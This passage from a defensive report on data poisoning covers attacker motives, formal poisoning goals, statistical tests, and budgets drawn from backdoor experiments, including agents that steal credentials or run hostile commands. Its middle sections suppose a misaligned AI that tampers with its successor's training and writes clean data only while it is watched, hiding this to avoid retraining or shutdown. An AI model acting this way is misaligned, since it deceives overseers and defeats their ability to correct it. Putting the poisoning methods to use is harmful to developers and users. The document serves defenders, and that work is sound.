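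Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to corrupt a leading model, and insiders and terrorists moderately likely. They leave out criminals because ransomware and theft pay better. That seems right for backdoors in leading models, but it doesn't apply to tampering in general, where spammers and marketers have been among the most active groups.

### AI systems that write or filter data

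Developers increasingly use AI models to produce training data. A model may write example conversations, rephrase web pages, rate answers or decide which documents to discard. Each of these jobs gives the model write access, as defined for the map of sources.

An attacker who corrupts a model that generates training data can affect every model trained on its output. Corrupting a filter has a similar effect, because a filter trained on poisoned examples will let more poisoned data through. In both cases, a human attacker is using the AI system, and the defender can trace the attack back to a person.

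In other cases, there may be no person tampering with the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made one model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with animals. They used the term "subliminal learning" for the passing of a trait from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it.

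A model can pass a preference to a second model trained on its output, even if that output is only numbers, when both derive from the same base model. They then start with the same or very similar parameters, and the first model's preference consists of small changes to those parameters. Training the second model to imitate the first moves its parameters in a similar direction, so it acquires the preference too. The same numbers don't have this effect on a model with different starting parameters.

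A developer that trains its next model on the output of the current one is therefore the most exposed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each example, because reading the data won't turn up any suspicious sentences. If the travel company has a copy of its assistant write practice conversations, and that copy favours one hotel chain, the preference could spread through conversations that never mention the chain. Using an unrelated model to write them should prevent this, though conversations that openly praise the chain could still teach the preference.

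In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported a stress test in which training data written by an AI model passed safety screening and still made another model misaligned.

### Whether intention is the right category

Data tampering is deliberate by definition, so subliminal learning counts as tampering only if somebody uses it on purpose. If nobody wanted the second model to favour owls, it is an accident, like a mislabelled email, although the files may be identical in both cases.

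The harder case is a model whose training has given it aims its developers did not want. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI as a threat actor beside states and insiders, and suggest that such a system might tamper with its successor's training to preserve its aims. In June 2026 they thought models probably lacked the abilities to do this but might soon gain them. Davidson and colleagues distinguish deception that a person deliberately trains into a system from deception that emerges from training unintentionally.

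That distinction matters for assigning blame and for deciding whether to look for a culprit. It is less useful for choosing a defence, since a defender can't easily establish whether a model intends anything. A more practical test is whether the source of the bad data responds to the defence. Sensor noise and subliminal traits don't change in response to a filter, so good records and ordinary quality checks can deal with them. A spammer does respond, and so does a model that writes clean data when it detects monitoring and different data when it doesn't. The developer has to treat such a model as an adversary, whether or not it has intentions.

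Lawsuits and bad publicity do not deter a model the way they might deter an employee. Banerjee and Aarne list retraining, modification or decommissioning as the consequences for a misaligned system that gets caught, and the prospect of these might give it a reason to hide what it had done.

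## Turning a motive into a goal that can be tested

Before a defender can test a model for tampering by an employee who wants to harm the company, they have to say which outputs would change if the employee succeeded. For example, companies increasingly use language models to sort security alerts. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small open models for this job. The models seemed to have improved, but they consistently dismissed genuine alerts about one particular user.

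An employee who plans to steal files may be after money or revenge, but in either case he wants the model to output "dismiss" when a genuine alert names his account. A defender can test for this by taking alerts known to be genuine, putting each employee's name into them in turn, and counting how often the model's output changes.

### Notation

Call the clean training data D and the attacker's examples P. P contains at most k examples, and the next section discusses how large k might be. Let f be the model the developer would get by training on D alone, and g the model they get by training on both D and P. Each poisoning goal is a statement about how g differs from f. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who replaces examples instead of adding them, and the definitions also work for that attacker.

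### Goals for poisoning

In an availability attack, the attacker wants g to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Researchers usually measure success by the increase err(g) − err(f), where err is the share of ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong. For models that predict a number, such as a price, they use the average squared error instead.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks an input c and the answer w he wants for it, and succeeds if g(c) = w. If he picks several inputs, his success rate is the share of them that get the answer he wants.

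Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, use coin tosses to study how much easier it is to change a single answer than an average. Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next toss will match the majority. The number of heads will usually be within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss and can change 100 of the recorded tosses (1%) can almost always make the majority differ from it. This raises the learner's error rate from 50% to about 98%. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a learner that makes some of its choices at random can do much better, with extra error of the order of ten percentage points when 1% of the record is changed.

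Subpopulation poisoning aims at a whole group of inputs. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, define the group with a filter F, where F(x) = 1 if input x belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. They measure two things:

- Target damage is err(g) − err(f) on inputs with F(x) = 1.
- Collateral damage is err(g) − err(f) on inputs with F(x) = 0.

The attacker wants high target damage and almost no collateral damage. If F picks out a single input, the attack is targeted poisoning, and if it picks out every input, the attack is an availability attack. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, 126 poisoned examples (about 0.5% of the training set) produced an error rate of 74% in one group, while accuracy on everything else stayed about the same.

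Testing a backdoor takes two measurements. The first is the attack success rate, the share of inputs for which g(t(x)) = w, where t(x) is the input x with the trigger added. The attacker wants this to be near 100%. The second is err(g) on inputs without the trigger, which the attacker wants to keep close to err(f). Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call the second measurement clean performance. They also define persistence as the attack success rate after the developer has changed the model, for example by fine-tuning it further.

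The success rate needs a baseline, because a clean model may already give the attacker's answer some of the time. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, therefore also report the increase over the original model. One of their backdoors makes a model refuse harmless requests about topics such as preventing self-harm. If the original model refused 30% of these requests and the poisoned one refuses 90%, the backdoor accounts for only 60 points. (The percentages are invented.)

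In that example the trigger is a topic, so nobody has to add anything to the input. This makes the attack very similar to subpopulation poisoning, and papers differ on which name they use. The name matters little to a tester, who has to think of the right topic in either case.

Testers also have to count the right outputs. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. One of their triggers was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After safety training, a classifier detected no consistent increase in unsafe answers, but the trigger still changed the answers drastically, often into incoherent text. The attacker had failed, but a test that counted only unsafe answers would have missed that a backdoor of some kind remained.

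Marketers usually want to shift a model's preference between two named things. The usual test is the name swap that Graf and colleagues used for Citroen and Renault. The measure is the share of questions on which g prefers the attacker's favourite, minus the same share for f. Graf and colleagues took this measure from Zhang and colleagues, who tried it on pairs such as HP and Epson printers. For product comparisons, Zhang and colleagues chose the favourite at random, so an existing bias towards famous brands is unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of the poison. This attack has no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the two products.

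The two things can also be groups of people. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, used subliminal learning on purpose. They told a model to assume a stereotype, had it write stories and code, and removed every text that mentioned the group. They then trained other models on what was left and asked them questions such as who had probably planted a bomb, where the only correct answer was "unknown". Their bias score combines how often a model picks the stereotyped answer with how often it fails to say "unknown". Training on the stories raised it by an average of 16 to 25 points, depending on the model. These are the highest values reached during training, measured against the original models rather than models trained on unbiased stories, so some of the rise may come from fine-tuning in general.

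### Altered inputs

When the attacker changes inputs instead of training data, the model f stays fixed. Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of an input x that the attacker can use. The attack succeeds on x if any version in S(x) makes f give a wrong answer, or the particular answer the attacker wants. The usual measure is the share of inputs on which the attack succeeds.

Deciding what belongs in S(x), the set of inputs the attacker can substitute for x, is difficult. For images, researchers often allow every change that moves no pixel value by more than a small amount, but an attacker who puts stickers on a road sign can change some pixels completely. For a spammer selling watches, S(x) contains every email that still advertises them. For indirect prompt injection, it contains every version of the model's input in which the attacker has rewritten one web page or email. The success rate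 for prompt injection is the share of attempts in which the model carries out the planted instruction.

Random changes are a poor test because the attacker will look for the worst version in S(x), so the tester has to search for it too. If the search finds nothing, either the model is safe or the search was too weak. Only a proof that covers all of S(x) can show that the model is safe.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

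An attacker who alters inputs can often try one version after another on the finished model. A poisoner has to choose P before the developer trains, so he needs to anticipate the result. Researchers write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

- **Outer problem (the attacker's):** choose P, with at most k examples, so that J(g) is as large as possible.
- **Inner problem (the developer's):** choose g so that its training loss on D and P is as small as possible.

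J is the attacker's measure of success, such as err(g) for an availability attack. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out that the same formula covers targeted attacks if J is computed only on the chosen inputs. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the outer problem for a targeted attack can also be to minimise the gap between g(c) and w, which makes both levels minimisations.

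Suppose a website estimates the price of a house as the average of nine recent sales, each at $300,000. A seller who can report false sales wants the estimate to be $350,000. He knows the website takes an average, so he can work backwards and find that one false sale at $800,000 is enough, since (9 × 300,000 + 800,000) / 10 = $350,000.

Now suppose he expects the website to discard any sale above $500,000. To avoid detection, he can report three false sales at exactly $500,000, two more than before. The estimate is still (9 × 300,000 + 3 × 500,000) / 12 = $350,000.

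Carnerero-Cano and colleagues build this trade-off into the outer problem, so their attacker maximises damage while minimising the risk of detection. They argue that real attackers will often prefer many slightly wrong examples to a few very wrong ones. If a company uses hundreds of sensors of the same make, for instance, someone who can compromise one can compromise the others with little extra effort.

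The attacker can't work backwards as easily with a neural network, because checking a single candidate for P exactly would take a full training run. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes how early attacks needed simple models whose inner problem had an exact solution. Later methods simulate only a few steps of training and adjust P based on the result. Sosnin and colleagues solve the whole problem exactly, but only for small linear models. Their solution also helps the defender, because no other P within the budget can do more damage.

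Most of the attackers in the earlier sections probably never solved anything like this two-level problem. A spammer can send emails filled with dictionary words, and a marketer can post the same praise on thousands of websites. The solution to the two-level problem therefore describes the worst that an attacker with a given budget could do, which may be much worse than what a typical attacker will do.

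### A test with 10,000 questions

If a model gets 90% of a 10,000-question test right, it would score slightly differently on another 10,000 similar questions. The standard error measures this variation, and here it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. By convention, researchers take a difference seriously when it exceeds about two standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses 1.96.

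An availability attack that lowers the score by 20 points, to 70%, is easy to notice because the drop is more than 60 standard errors. Vassilev and colleagues say that standard performance metrics usually reveal availability attacks, though by then the developer has already paid for the training.

On a test set of 10,000 examples, a targeted attack that turns ten right answers into wrong ones lowers accuracy from 90% to 89.9%. That drop is a third of a standard error, and chance alone produces a difference at least that large about three-quarters of the time.

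A longer test would make the ten answers harder to detect. With a million questions, the standard error falls to 0.03 points, but ten answers change the score by only 0.001 points. Both calculations also assume that the test contains the ten inputs. If the attacker's target is an email that nobody has sent yet, the score doesn't change.

Comparing two models question by question can detect smaller differences than comparing total scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it because models tend to get the same questions wrong, so much of the chance variation cancels out. If the ten answers were the only difference between f and g, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03 points, and the attack's effect would be about three standard errors, large enough to detect.

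But two models trained on the same clean data can also disagree, because training involves random choices. Suppose exactly one of them is right on 4% of the questions, and each model is right on half of those. The standard error is then 0.2 points, so the ten answers again can't be detected. In any case, a defender who had a clean f to compare with could just use f.

Damage to a small group of inputs needs its own test. If a group makes up 1% of the inputs and its error rate rises by 50 points, the overall score drops by only half a point. A defender who splits the test into 100 groups of 100 inputs gets a standard error of about 3 points in each, so the damaged group is obvious. This works only if one of the groups roughly matches the attacker's target. Jagielski and colleagues let an algorithm find clusters of similar inputs to attack, and such a cluster may not match any category a tester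 would think of.

Detecting a small shift in a model's preferences takes many questions. If the clean model favours each of two companies about half the time, a shift of 3 percentage points reaches two standard errors only with about 2,200 questions per model.

### Why a good score is not evidence against a backdoor

A test result is evidence against a backdoor only if a backdoored model would be less likely than a clean one to produce it. People often mistake good average accuracy for such evidence, even though a backdoored model can score just as well. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a backdoor, and that a clean model would pass an accuracy test 95% of the time. If a backdoored model would also pass 95% of the time, the chance is still 2% after a pass. The same pass would almost rule out an availability attack that lowers accuracy by 20 points.

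The experiments support treating the two pass rates as similar. In another attack by Zhang and colleagues, a trigger made models produce gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, they produced gibberish at a rate indistinguishable from that of clean models.

Wu and colleagues designed poisoned datasets that improve a model's benchmark score, so that developers will want to use them. They tested 30 combinations of task, model and attack scenario. The score rose in all 30, so a developer who accepts any dataset that improves the score would have accepted the poisoned data every time. The backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs. For two of the three tasks, they compared the poisoned model with one that had received no extra fine-tuning, so clean data might have raised the score just as much.

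Some poisoning does lower average scores. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that versions of GPT-4o tuned on poisoned medical examples performed about as well on medical exams as versions tuned on clean ones. But on one exam, the model with poisoned vaccine examples scored 69.9% and its clean counterpart 73.6%, a gap of 3.7 standard errors. A developer with both models might well have investigated, but one with only the poisoned model would have had nothing to compare its score with. A surprisingly bad score is therefore a reason to look for tampering, but a good score does little to rule it out.

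To measure the attack success rate, the tester needs inputs that contain the trigger. If the trigger is a single word from a vocabulary of 50,000, the tester can try every word. But a two-word trigger could be any of 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and if the trigger is a topic or writing style, there is no complete list to try.

### Matching tests to motives

An attacker's motive helps testers choose which names, topics and accounts to put in the test. The table pairs the attackers from earlier sections with the goals that would serve them.

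| Who, and what they want | Goal | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer who wants his mail delivered | Subpopulation poisoning or altered inputs | Error rate on recent spam, campaign by campaign |
| Spammer who wants people to turn the filter off | Availability attack | Error rate on all mail |
| Bidder who wants a rival's offer to disappear | Targeted poisoning | Realistic offers from each current bidder |
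| Employee who wants to hide a theft | Subpopulation poisoning | Genuine alerts with the user names swapped |
| Company that wants recommendations | Shifted preference | Questions with the company names swapped, also put to an older or unrelated model |
| Artist who wants a style left alone | Subpopulation poisoning | Image quality, subject by subject |
| Users who want a shocking post | Altered inputs, or poisoning if the chatbot learns from them | People who try to provoke one |
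| Poison Fountain, which wants worse models | Availability attack | Error rate overall and for each type of task |
| Insider who wants hidden control | Backdoor | Inputs with likely triggers; inspection of the training data |

Poison Fountain's row includes each type of task because its known samples are computer code. If code makes up 5% of a test and the error rate on code rises by 10 points, the overall score falls by only half a point.

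The insider's row is the least satisfactory, because a secretly loyal system of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe might have no fixed trigger and no single output that a tester could count. The defender can test for narrower versions, such as a model that favours one named politician, but a model that passes those tests could still have the broader loyalty.

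## Setting the attacker's budget and knowledge

The attacker's optimisation problem did not set a value for k, the maximum number of examples he can add, which is called the poisoning budget. A threat model has to include this limit, because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole training set and no defence would help. It also has to specify what the attacker knows when he adds the examples.

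### A share of the data or a number of examples

Many papers on poisoning state the budget as a share of the training data, such as 1%. This makes the attacker's resources depend on the size of the victim's dataset. If a developer doubles its web crawl, an attacker with a 1% budget controls twice as many pages, although he has no more time or money. Souly, Rando and colleagues raise this objection in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) to earlier work on language models, including the experiments in which Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data.

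The table converts between the two units. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens each.

| Budget | Corpus of 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of tokens | 7,100 documents | 155,000 documents | 8.9 million documents |
| 0.001% of tokens | 71 documents | 1,550 documents | 89,000 documents |
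| 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | 0.000003% |

If 250 documents are enough to attack a corpus of any size, a budget of 0.001% is too small to matter in the first column and far more than the attacker needs in the last.

### The 250-document experiments

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size, they also trained the two smallest models on half and twice that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

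The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers compared the model's output with and without the trigger using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

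The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was as vulnerable as the smallest one, although the poisoned share of its training data was about 20 times smaller.

A further experiment continued the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

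Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when trigger words followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the switch to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. A formula they fitted to the GPT-3.5 results implies that a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by only about a sixth, though they warn that other formulas could fit similar data.

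The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant as the amount of clean data changes, but other settings matter a great deal. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the number rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. The order of the data mattered too. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning and enough clean examples followed, the backdoor almost disappeared.

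### What the 250 figure leaves open

The pretraining experiments behind the 250-document figure tested only gibberish and a change of language, though people often quote the figure as if it applied to any model and any behaviour. Souly and colleagues chose these two behaviours partly because a model that has only been pretrained will usually continue harmful text anyway, so researchers can't tell whether a backdoor for harmful answers has worked until after safety training. The fine-tuning experiments did test a harmful goal, but an attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data for that. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the result as one about simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours.

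The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sensibly argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

Later training also weakened the backdoors. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by showing poisoned models German questions with English answers. As few as 100 of these examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it fell almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They did not test the gibberish backdoor against realistic safety training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that three of the four attack goals tested earlier by Zhang and colleagues measurably survived such training,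 but those attacks poisoned 0.1% of the data.

### Replications and disputes in 2026

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but their attack needed many more. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work as an agent that steals the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test of dilution than Souly and colleagues'.

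Clean examples also made backdoors less likely to activate without the trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors rarely activated without it, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. An attacker who adds more poisoned examples than there are clean ones therefore gets a backdoor that is easier to notice.

Other attacks needed fewer examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. Success also depends on which poisoned examples are used. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) varied only that choice, keeping the model, clean data, trigger, goal and number of poisoned examples fixed, and success ranged from 3% to 80%.

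The most direct test of a harmful goal comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The planted documents were written like ordinary technical documentation and stated that a certain trigger goes with a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice.

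With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the largest model ran the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. This measure is generous because a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. If all prompts were equally likely to work, a model that produced the command in 5% of attempts would score about 81%.

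So a harmful backdoor from pretraining can survive clean later training. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as having already shown this, but the appendix to Souly and colleagues' paper reports the opposite. Hu and colleagues' main experiment also used a far larger budget, roughly 500,000 documents, a figure inferred from their smaller test, which used 2,500 documents, 200 times fewer. At the 0.13% inclusion rate from the web-comment experiments, an attacker would have to try about 380 million pages to get 500,000 documents into a corpus. With 2,500 documents, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that result comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger, so it is weak evidence of how well the file path would work on the same budget.

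| Backdoor | Added during | Failed or nearly failed | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Depends on settings | 50 to 90 examples |
| Stealing credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 examples | About 1,000 examples |
| Running a hostile command (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining, with clean training afterwards | 2,500 documents, weaker trigger | About 500,000 documents, stronger trigger |

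More complex behaviours plausibly need more poison, but these experiments also differ in their models, triggers and definitions of success.

The two studies also found different effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable at every stage, while Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed more of a planted preference from larger models. The attackers' goals were different, and nobody has yet tested both on the same models. Until then, a defender has no good reason to assume that size alone will make a model safer.

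### When a share is the better unit

Clean data probably does so little against these backdoors because the trigger almost never appears in it. A model can't learn from a billion ordinary web pages what should follow a string that none of them contains. Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples that had little effect on their own produced a backdoor once the researchers added similar clean examples without the trigger.

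The situation is different when clean data covers the same subject as the poison. Thousands of honest pages about Renault compete with a comment that praises Citroen. Nightshade's results are consistent with this, since the attack needed a number of poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the same concept. The budget for planting a false claim is therefore probably best measured as a share of the text on that topic. If a corpus has 10,000 documents about a drug, 200 false ones amount to 2%. In a data void with only 50 clean documents, the same 200 would make up four-fifths of the training documents on the subject.

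The best-known budget for false claims is 0.001% of the training tokens. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Medicine*, replaced that share with medical falsehoods, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. On the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. The percentage also understates how concentrated the attack was, because most of a training corpus has nothing to do with medicine and the falsehoods were a much larger share of the medical text.

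A share is also the natural unit for an availability attack, which has to outweigh good data throughout the dataset. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of clean and poisoned models and measured how much worse the poisoned ones predicted ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a were 0.5 (an invented value), raising the share from 0.1% to 1% would roughly triple the damage. Halder and colleagues did not test whether the share or the number matters more. But if their formula holds, Poison Fountain has to produce more poison to do the same damage whenever developers collect more clean data, which a backdoor attacker may not have to do.

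### Budgets spread over several stages

A developer who sets a separate attacker budget for each training stage can miss an attacker who corrupts data in two of them. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, using models trained first on example answers and then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Their backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that contain an ordinary-sounding phrase.

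On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning up to 4% of the example answers had no effect by the end of training, because clean preference data suppressed the backdoor. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs worked 92.8% of the time. Poisoning both 0.5% of the example answers and 1% of the preference pairs worked every time.

Splitting the budget helped the attacker only slightly here, but it helped much more when the developer trained a separate scoring model on the preference pairs and then used it to train the language model. Poisoning either stage alone then had almost no effect, but poisoning both succeeded on the larger models, so testing each stage separately would have missed the attack.

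These percentages are awkward to use as budgets. The 0.5% is a share of the 4,500 examples in which the model refuses a harmful request, so it means about 23 examples, or 0.09% of the 24,500 in that stage. It can't be meaningfully added to the 1%, which is a share of a different dataset. A defender should set the budget as a number of records, because the attacker's effort depends on how many they have to corrupt.

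Sanderson and colleagues got their strong results by poisoning both stages with the same trigger, though they present the work as a warning about several attackers. When they gave two attackers different triggers, the poison from the later stage dominated. The more realistic concern is one person with access to both stages, such as an employee of a company that sells both example answers and ratings.

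### Why defenders assume that the attacker knows everything

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works, including its defences. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a description of it, with only the key kept secret. An army can replace a key much faster than a whole cipher. For machine learning, this means planning for an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and works around it.

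Secrets about training can leak through employees who change jobs, developers who publish their filters, and contractors who see the data they label. One leak can undo all of the protection. Suppose a secret filtering rule lets through 1% of poisoned documents, but anyone who knows the rule can get all of them through. If there is a 10% chance that the rule leaks this year, the expected share that gets through is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%, and almost all of that comes from the leak. An openly published rule that always stops 90% would do slightly better on average and would never fail completely.

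An attacker may not need to know what the developer keeps secret. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design, the clean data, the later training or even the chat template, which marks who is speaking in a conversation. When they planted imitation conversations in other formats, the file-path trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts. When they planted documentation in ordinary prose, which needs no template, it worked on 92.7%. Keeping the template secret may have helped against the imitation conversations, but it didn't protect against the documentation.

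An attacker who knows more can also do more damage with the same budget. A defender who tests a model with randomly chosen poison is in effect assuming an attacker who can't tell good examples from bad ones, and *Pick Your Poison* suggests that this can badly understate the risk. Measuring the exact effect of one set of examples takes a fine-tuning run, and there are over 10^139 ways to pick 100 examples from 1,000, so an attacker needs a faster way to choose and a similar model to practise on. If the defender fine-tunes a popular open model, the attacker can download the same one.

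A developer still doesn't have to publish everything. Secrecy can delay an attacker and make him waste effort on attacks that don't work, but it is a mistake to depend on it.

### Whether researchers are too generous to attackers

Critics of poisoning research say it studies attackers who hardly exist. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who build AI systems what outsiders could access (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). Of these, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. Yet of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey of the field, 13 assumed the attacker controlled 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 assumed 10% to 30%.

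Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge also often failed to match practice. Three-quarters of the practitioners said outsiders could not access the model itself. Only 4.1% described a system that met the conditions for a white-box attack on its inputs, compared with 34.6% for attacks that don't require access to the model.

The criticism of the 10% to 30% assumption seems right. An attacker who can rewrite a quarter of a company's data probably has easier ways to harm it, and a defence that fails against such an attacker may still be worth having. But the criticism doesn't show that most of these companies are safe from poisoning, and Grosse and colleagues don't claim that it does.

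In their own survey, about 42% of people whose finished training set was closed to outsiders said that at least some of the data came from public sources, and 10% said that more than three-quarters did. An outsider can change such data before the company collects it. Almost half of all participants fine-tuned models someone else had made, so an attacker could poison the original model without touching the company's data. The survey dates from mid-2023, when far fewer companies were building on large language models, and it left out people who only used products such as ChatGPT.

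Older papers exaggerated the share of the data an attacker can control, but later experiments show that an attacker with a realistic share can still succeed. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company where an attacker can reach only 1% of the data, less than most published attacks required. If the company has a million training examples, that is 10,000, about ten times what Pallakonda and colleagues needed to install a backdoor that steals credentials.

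### The same dispute in federated learning

Researchers have had a similar argument about federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier work had assumed attackers could compromise far more participants than they plausibly could. Under assumptions they considered realistic for deployed systems, even simple defences that need little computation held up well.

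The arithmetic supports Shejwalkar and colleagues for large systems. Controlling 20% of a million phones means taking over 200,000 of them, and most of those will not take part in any given round of training. But in a network of ten hospitals, a single dishonest hospital is 10% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that make the shared model worse in general, where the attacker's difficulty is outweighing the honest participants. Their result is less reassuring about backdoors, which honest participants may do little to dilute.

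Much of the disagreement goes away if a defender treats knowledge and data differently. An attacker who learns how a filter works can reuse that knowledge and share it freely, but each additional phone, account or web page he uses takes more money or effort. The defender can therefore reasonably assume the worst about what attackers know while using realistic estimates of how much data they can add or change.

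### Choosing a budget

The defender can start with the map of sources and estimate, for each source, how many records one attacker could write before the next training run and what they would cost. The estimate should first count what the attacker has to buy or control, such as accounts, domains or devices, and then convert that into training examples. For instance, if the travel company trains on at most ten support transcripts per customer, an attacker needs 75 accounts to place 750 poisoned transcripts. If accounts cost $2 each, he spends $150, which a hotel owner could easily recover from a few extra bookings.

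An attacker with those 75 accounts can do less than it seems, because customers write only their own side of a conversation, while the attackers in most backdoor experiments also write the answers. The contractor who removes customers' names from the transcripts can change both sides of all 20,000, so he needs a separate budget that covers the whole dataset. The company can't work out a budget for the model it downloaded. It can only ask the publisher, or assume that somebody could have placed in the model's training data the few hundred documents that sufficed for a simple backdoor.

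The defender then compares the amount of data the attacker can tamper with to the amounts that have worked in experiments on a similar goal. This amount is measured as a number of examples for a backdoor, a share of the text on the topic for a false claim, and a share of all the training data for general damage. If the attacker can tamper with close to the smallest amount that has worked, the defender should treat the attack as feasible, because better-chosen examples could make up the difference. The defender can assume a smaller budget for an attacker who is after money, but not for a state or for people who want to stop AI altogether.

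A budget may be too high if it exceeds the number of records the source has ever supplied, if it would cost more than the attack could be worth, or if it rises every year only because the dataset has grown. It may also be too high if the attacker could get what he wants more easily some other way. For example, somebody who can rewrite 30% of a company's training files can probably replace the finished model. A budget is also useless for choosing between defences if all of them fail against it.

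A budget is too low if the logs record one account or supplier contributing more than the budget allows the attacker. A budget is suspicious if it equals the most that the company's preferred defence can withstand, especially if that defence is certified, because the proof doesn't cover attacks beyond the stated budget. A budget can also become too low after it is set if access gets easier or less expensive, for example when posting software improves or a batch of domains lapses.

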